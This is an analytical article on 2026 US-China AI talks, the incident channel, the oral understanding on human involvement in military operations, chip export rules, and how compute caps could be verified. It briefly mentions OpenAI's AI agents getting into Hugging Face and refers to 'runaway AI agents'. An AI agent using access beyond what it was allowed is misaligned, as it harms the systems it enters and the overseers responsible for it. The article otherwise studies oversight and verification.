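At a summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, alongside trade negotiations. Days later, in Washington, the two presidents approved a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the two governments described these results in similar terms. However, the White House said both sides would use Trump's term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

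A channel between the two governments could be useful if an AI system did something that looked like an attack. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power grid the way OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

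An earlier military hotline gives reason for caution. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. Defense officials from both sides met again in early November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. A government can stop answering at any time, and it may be most tempted to do so during the crises the channel is meant for.

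Bessent hoped the dialogue would lead to shared protocols on runaway AI agents and on hackers who don't work for any state. In the same interview, reported in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. He evidently regarded the pace of development as a matter for the companies, not for negotiation with China. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). This language is friendly but fits poorly with inspection, which is a way of guarding against each other.

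### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent thought competition over AI would not affect this understanding. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

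On the same day, Trump described something broader, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The Chinese account is vaguer about military use. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent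 described.

The 2026 understanding covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is less firm, because only one side has described it, and only orally. It also leaves the important terms undefined, so a commander might satisfy it by approving a whole operation in which software chose every target. Both armed forces could probably keep doing what they already do and claim to comply.

During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. This doesn't strictly contradict his promise of guardrails, since he could accept a deal with Xi while rejecting rules made by an international body. His administration had opposed such rules for months. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies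 to oversee AI.

The G20's leaders were due to meet in December in Miami, where Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, would take over the group's presidency. He wanted an international AI pact ready for the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. He was expected to avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. The more immediate test was the next round of the US–China dialogue, which the two sides had set for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

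### Chip restrictions in the same week

The US Commerce Department announced its rule on foreign data centers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the license requirement for shipments to five countries exempts US-based companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

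CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account of the talks did not mention chips. But Xi said the two sides should manage differences they could not immediately resolve and keep conflicts from escalating. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets this as a veiled reference to the new rules. It also quotes Zhu Feng, a Chinese international relations scholar, who warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits could change.

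| Item | Kind | What it requires | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Meeting | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Written statement by both | Humans decide on nuclear use | No |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Channel | Further meetings | Only that they take place |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Channel | Contact after an undefined "incident" | Only that someone answers |
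| Humans in major operations, November 2026 | Oral statement by one side | Undefined human involvement | No |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Promise | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Chip restrictions, November 2026 | Rule made by the United States alone | Licenses for chips and remote access | Partly, from sales and customer records |

None of these is a slowdown, and all fall short of even the lowest level of agreement with China that Amodei proposed in September, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The chip rule is the only item with a numerical threshold, but it is an American measure against China, so Chinese officials have little reason to see it as a step toward a mutual limit.

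### What a development limit would have to measure

The simplest limit on AI development is a cap on the computation used to train one model. Inspectors would need to know where the large data centers are, how many AI chips each contains, and what the chips are doing. They would also need a way to find undeclared sites.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The treaty would also require monitoring of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s.

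The two thresholds are consistent. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 chip-days, so 16 chips would need five years to finish it and 750 would need less than six weeks. The American chip rule's threshold of about 750 H100s per data center is therefore far too high to enforce a cap like MIRI's.

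Large data centers are hard to hide because they need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. One with 100,000 H100s uses roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Epoch AI already tracks the largest American sites using satellite images and building permits. Counting chips is also possible in principle, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and buyers usually order them in bulk. The count is less certain in China, where domestic production is growing and chips have been smuggled in for years.

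Researchers disagree about how ready the verification methods are. MIRI believes its treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though it warns that better training methods could weaken the treaty and that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually rely on these methods, but developers have yet to build or rigorously test many of the devices.

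The two estimates differ partly because the agreements would do different things. MIRI's proposed agreement would stop nearly all large training runs, so inspectors would mainly have to establish that none was happening. Baker and colleagues want companies to be able to keep developing and using powerful AI under rules, without exposing their secrets, which requires much more precise instruments. A slowdown falls somewhere between the two.

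### Inspecting one data center

Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese company's data center. The company has declared 20,000 chips and promised not to train any model above an agreed cap.

American inspectors start by checking the Chinese company's chip count. They pick serial numbers at random from its declared list and ask to see those chips. If the company declared 20,000 chips but had secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, checking 60 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had moved only 200, they would need to check about 300. This method is cheap and reliable, but the Americans learn which chips the company owns. If some are smuggled Nvidia chips, an honest declaration is also a list of export violations, which Washington could use to close the smuggling route.

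Inspectors next have to establish what the chips are doing. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while answering users' questions needs only small groups of chips to work together. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups, or require the company to limit the connections so that large training runs become impractical. The distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, because much of that work looks like ordinary use.

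If the company trains smaller models, the inspectors must also confirm that each run was as small as the company claims. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information about the run to prove how it had produced that model. Inspectors could then have a sealed computer inside the building repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run and report only whether the results matched.

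The sealed computer would protect the model's weights quite well. A model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte, so if the computer could send out only 1,000 bytes a day, copying the weights would take more than two million years. It would protect the company's methods less well, because someone could describe a valuable training technique in a few hundred words. Letting out only a pass or a fail would therefore be safer.

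The two sides would also have to settle who builds the sealed computer, since Chinese officials would worry that an American one could be used to spy on them, and American officials that a Chinese one was built to report whatever its makers wanted. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. One answer is to install two computers, one from each country, and accept a result only when both produce it. Each side would still need to take the other's machine apart first to look for hidden transmitters.

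For this company, the monitoring trade-off might not rule out a deal. Its data center is probably already visible from space, and inspectors could learn little about its models from a pass-or-fail result. The chip inventory is the larger danger, because the United States is trying to restrict China's supply. An amnesty for chips already in China would remove much of that danger, but Congress was considering tighter export controls at the time.

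Washington would find it harder to accept Chinese inspections of American data centers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run commercial AI and also host secure data centers for the Pentagon. If classified and commercial work shared a site, Chinese inspectors would enter a military facility. The companies could move the two into separate buildings, but China would then know which buildings to target in a war.

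### Smaller runs, better software and military sites

Skeptics argue that chips will become a poor measure of what a country can build. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that software improvements halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years at that rate, developers could stay under a fixed cap and train a model that would have needed eight times as much computation when the cap was set. Governments could lower the cap on a schedule, but they would have to guess the rate of improvement and inspect more data centers with each reduction. MIRI's treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, but this would be much harder to verify than a cap because a researcher can develop an idea with a whiteboard and a few chips.

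Smaller runs are also easier to hide. In 2024, DeepSeek trained the main version of its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about two months, and the model was competitive with leading American models of the time. A cluster of that size uses around three megawatts, no more than many factories. Satellites would probably miss it, so other governments would have to rely on purchase records, spies or a whistleblower. If they found the cluster only after the run had ended, the developer could already have copied the weights to other sites.

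Neither government is likely to open its military sites to inspectors. A treaty could instead let each side keep a fixed number of uninspected chips, too few for a forbidden training run. If the treaty capped training runs at 10^24 operations, the allowance would be about 79 H100s, the number that would reach the cap in a year. No modern armed force would accept so few. A cap of 10^26 would allow about 7,900. A modest slowdown with a high cap is therefore much easier to reconcile with military secrecy than a near-total halt. But a high cap also permits more powerful models, and as software improved, the same cap would permit still more powerful ones every year.

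Politics may also prevent an agreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The meeting's published results support his view, although the two governments may have privately discussed things they were not ready to announce.

### What could work before trust exists

Each side could already watch the other's largest data centers from space, track sales of chips and cooling equipment, and encourage whistleblowers, all without the other's permission. These methods could reveal a new site on the scale of the largest American ones, though they would seldom show what it was being used for. The two countries might therefore be able to verify a limit on building very large data centers without inspectors, much as spies could count battleships between the wars.

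Governments could also exchange declarations of their largest commercial sites and try out counting methods at one site each. Mistakes would do little harm because the locations are mostly known. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent proposed sharing methods for testing models before their release, which would be easier still. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted both this and a direct way to warn of serious incidents. Sharing test methods would not limit anyone's progress, but it could help both governments agree on which models are dangerous enough to need limits.

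The two sides cannot verify training runs by repeating parts of them on sealed computers until both have built the equipment and examined each other's. At almost any level of trust short of alliance, neither government would accept chips that the other could shut down remotely, or inspections inside its military data centers. Without such inspections, a treaty can restrain a military program only by limiting how many chips reach it. That requires a reliable count of the chips China already has, but American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide theirs.
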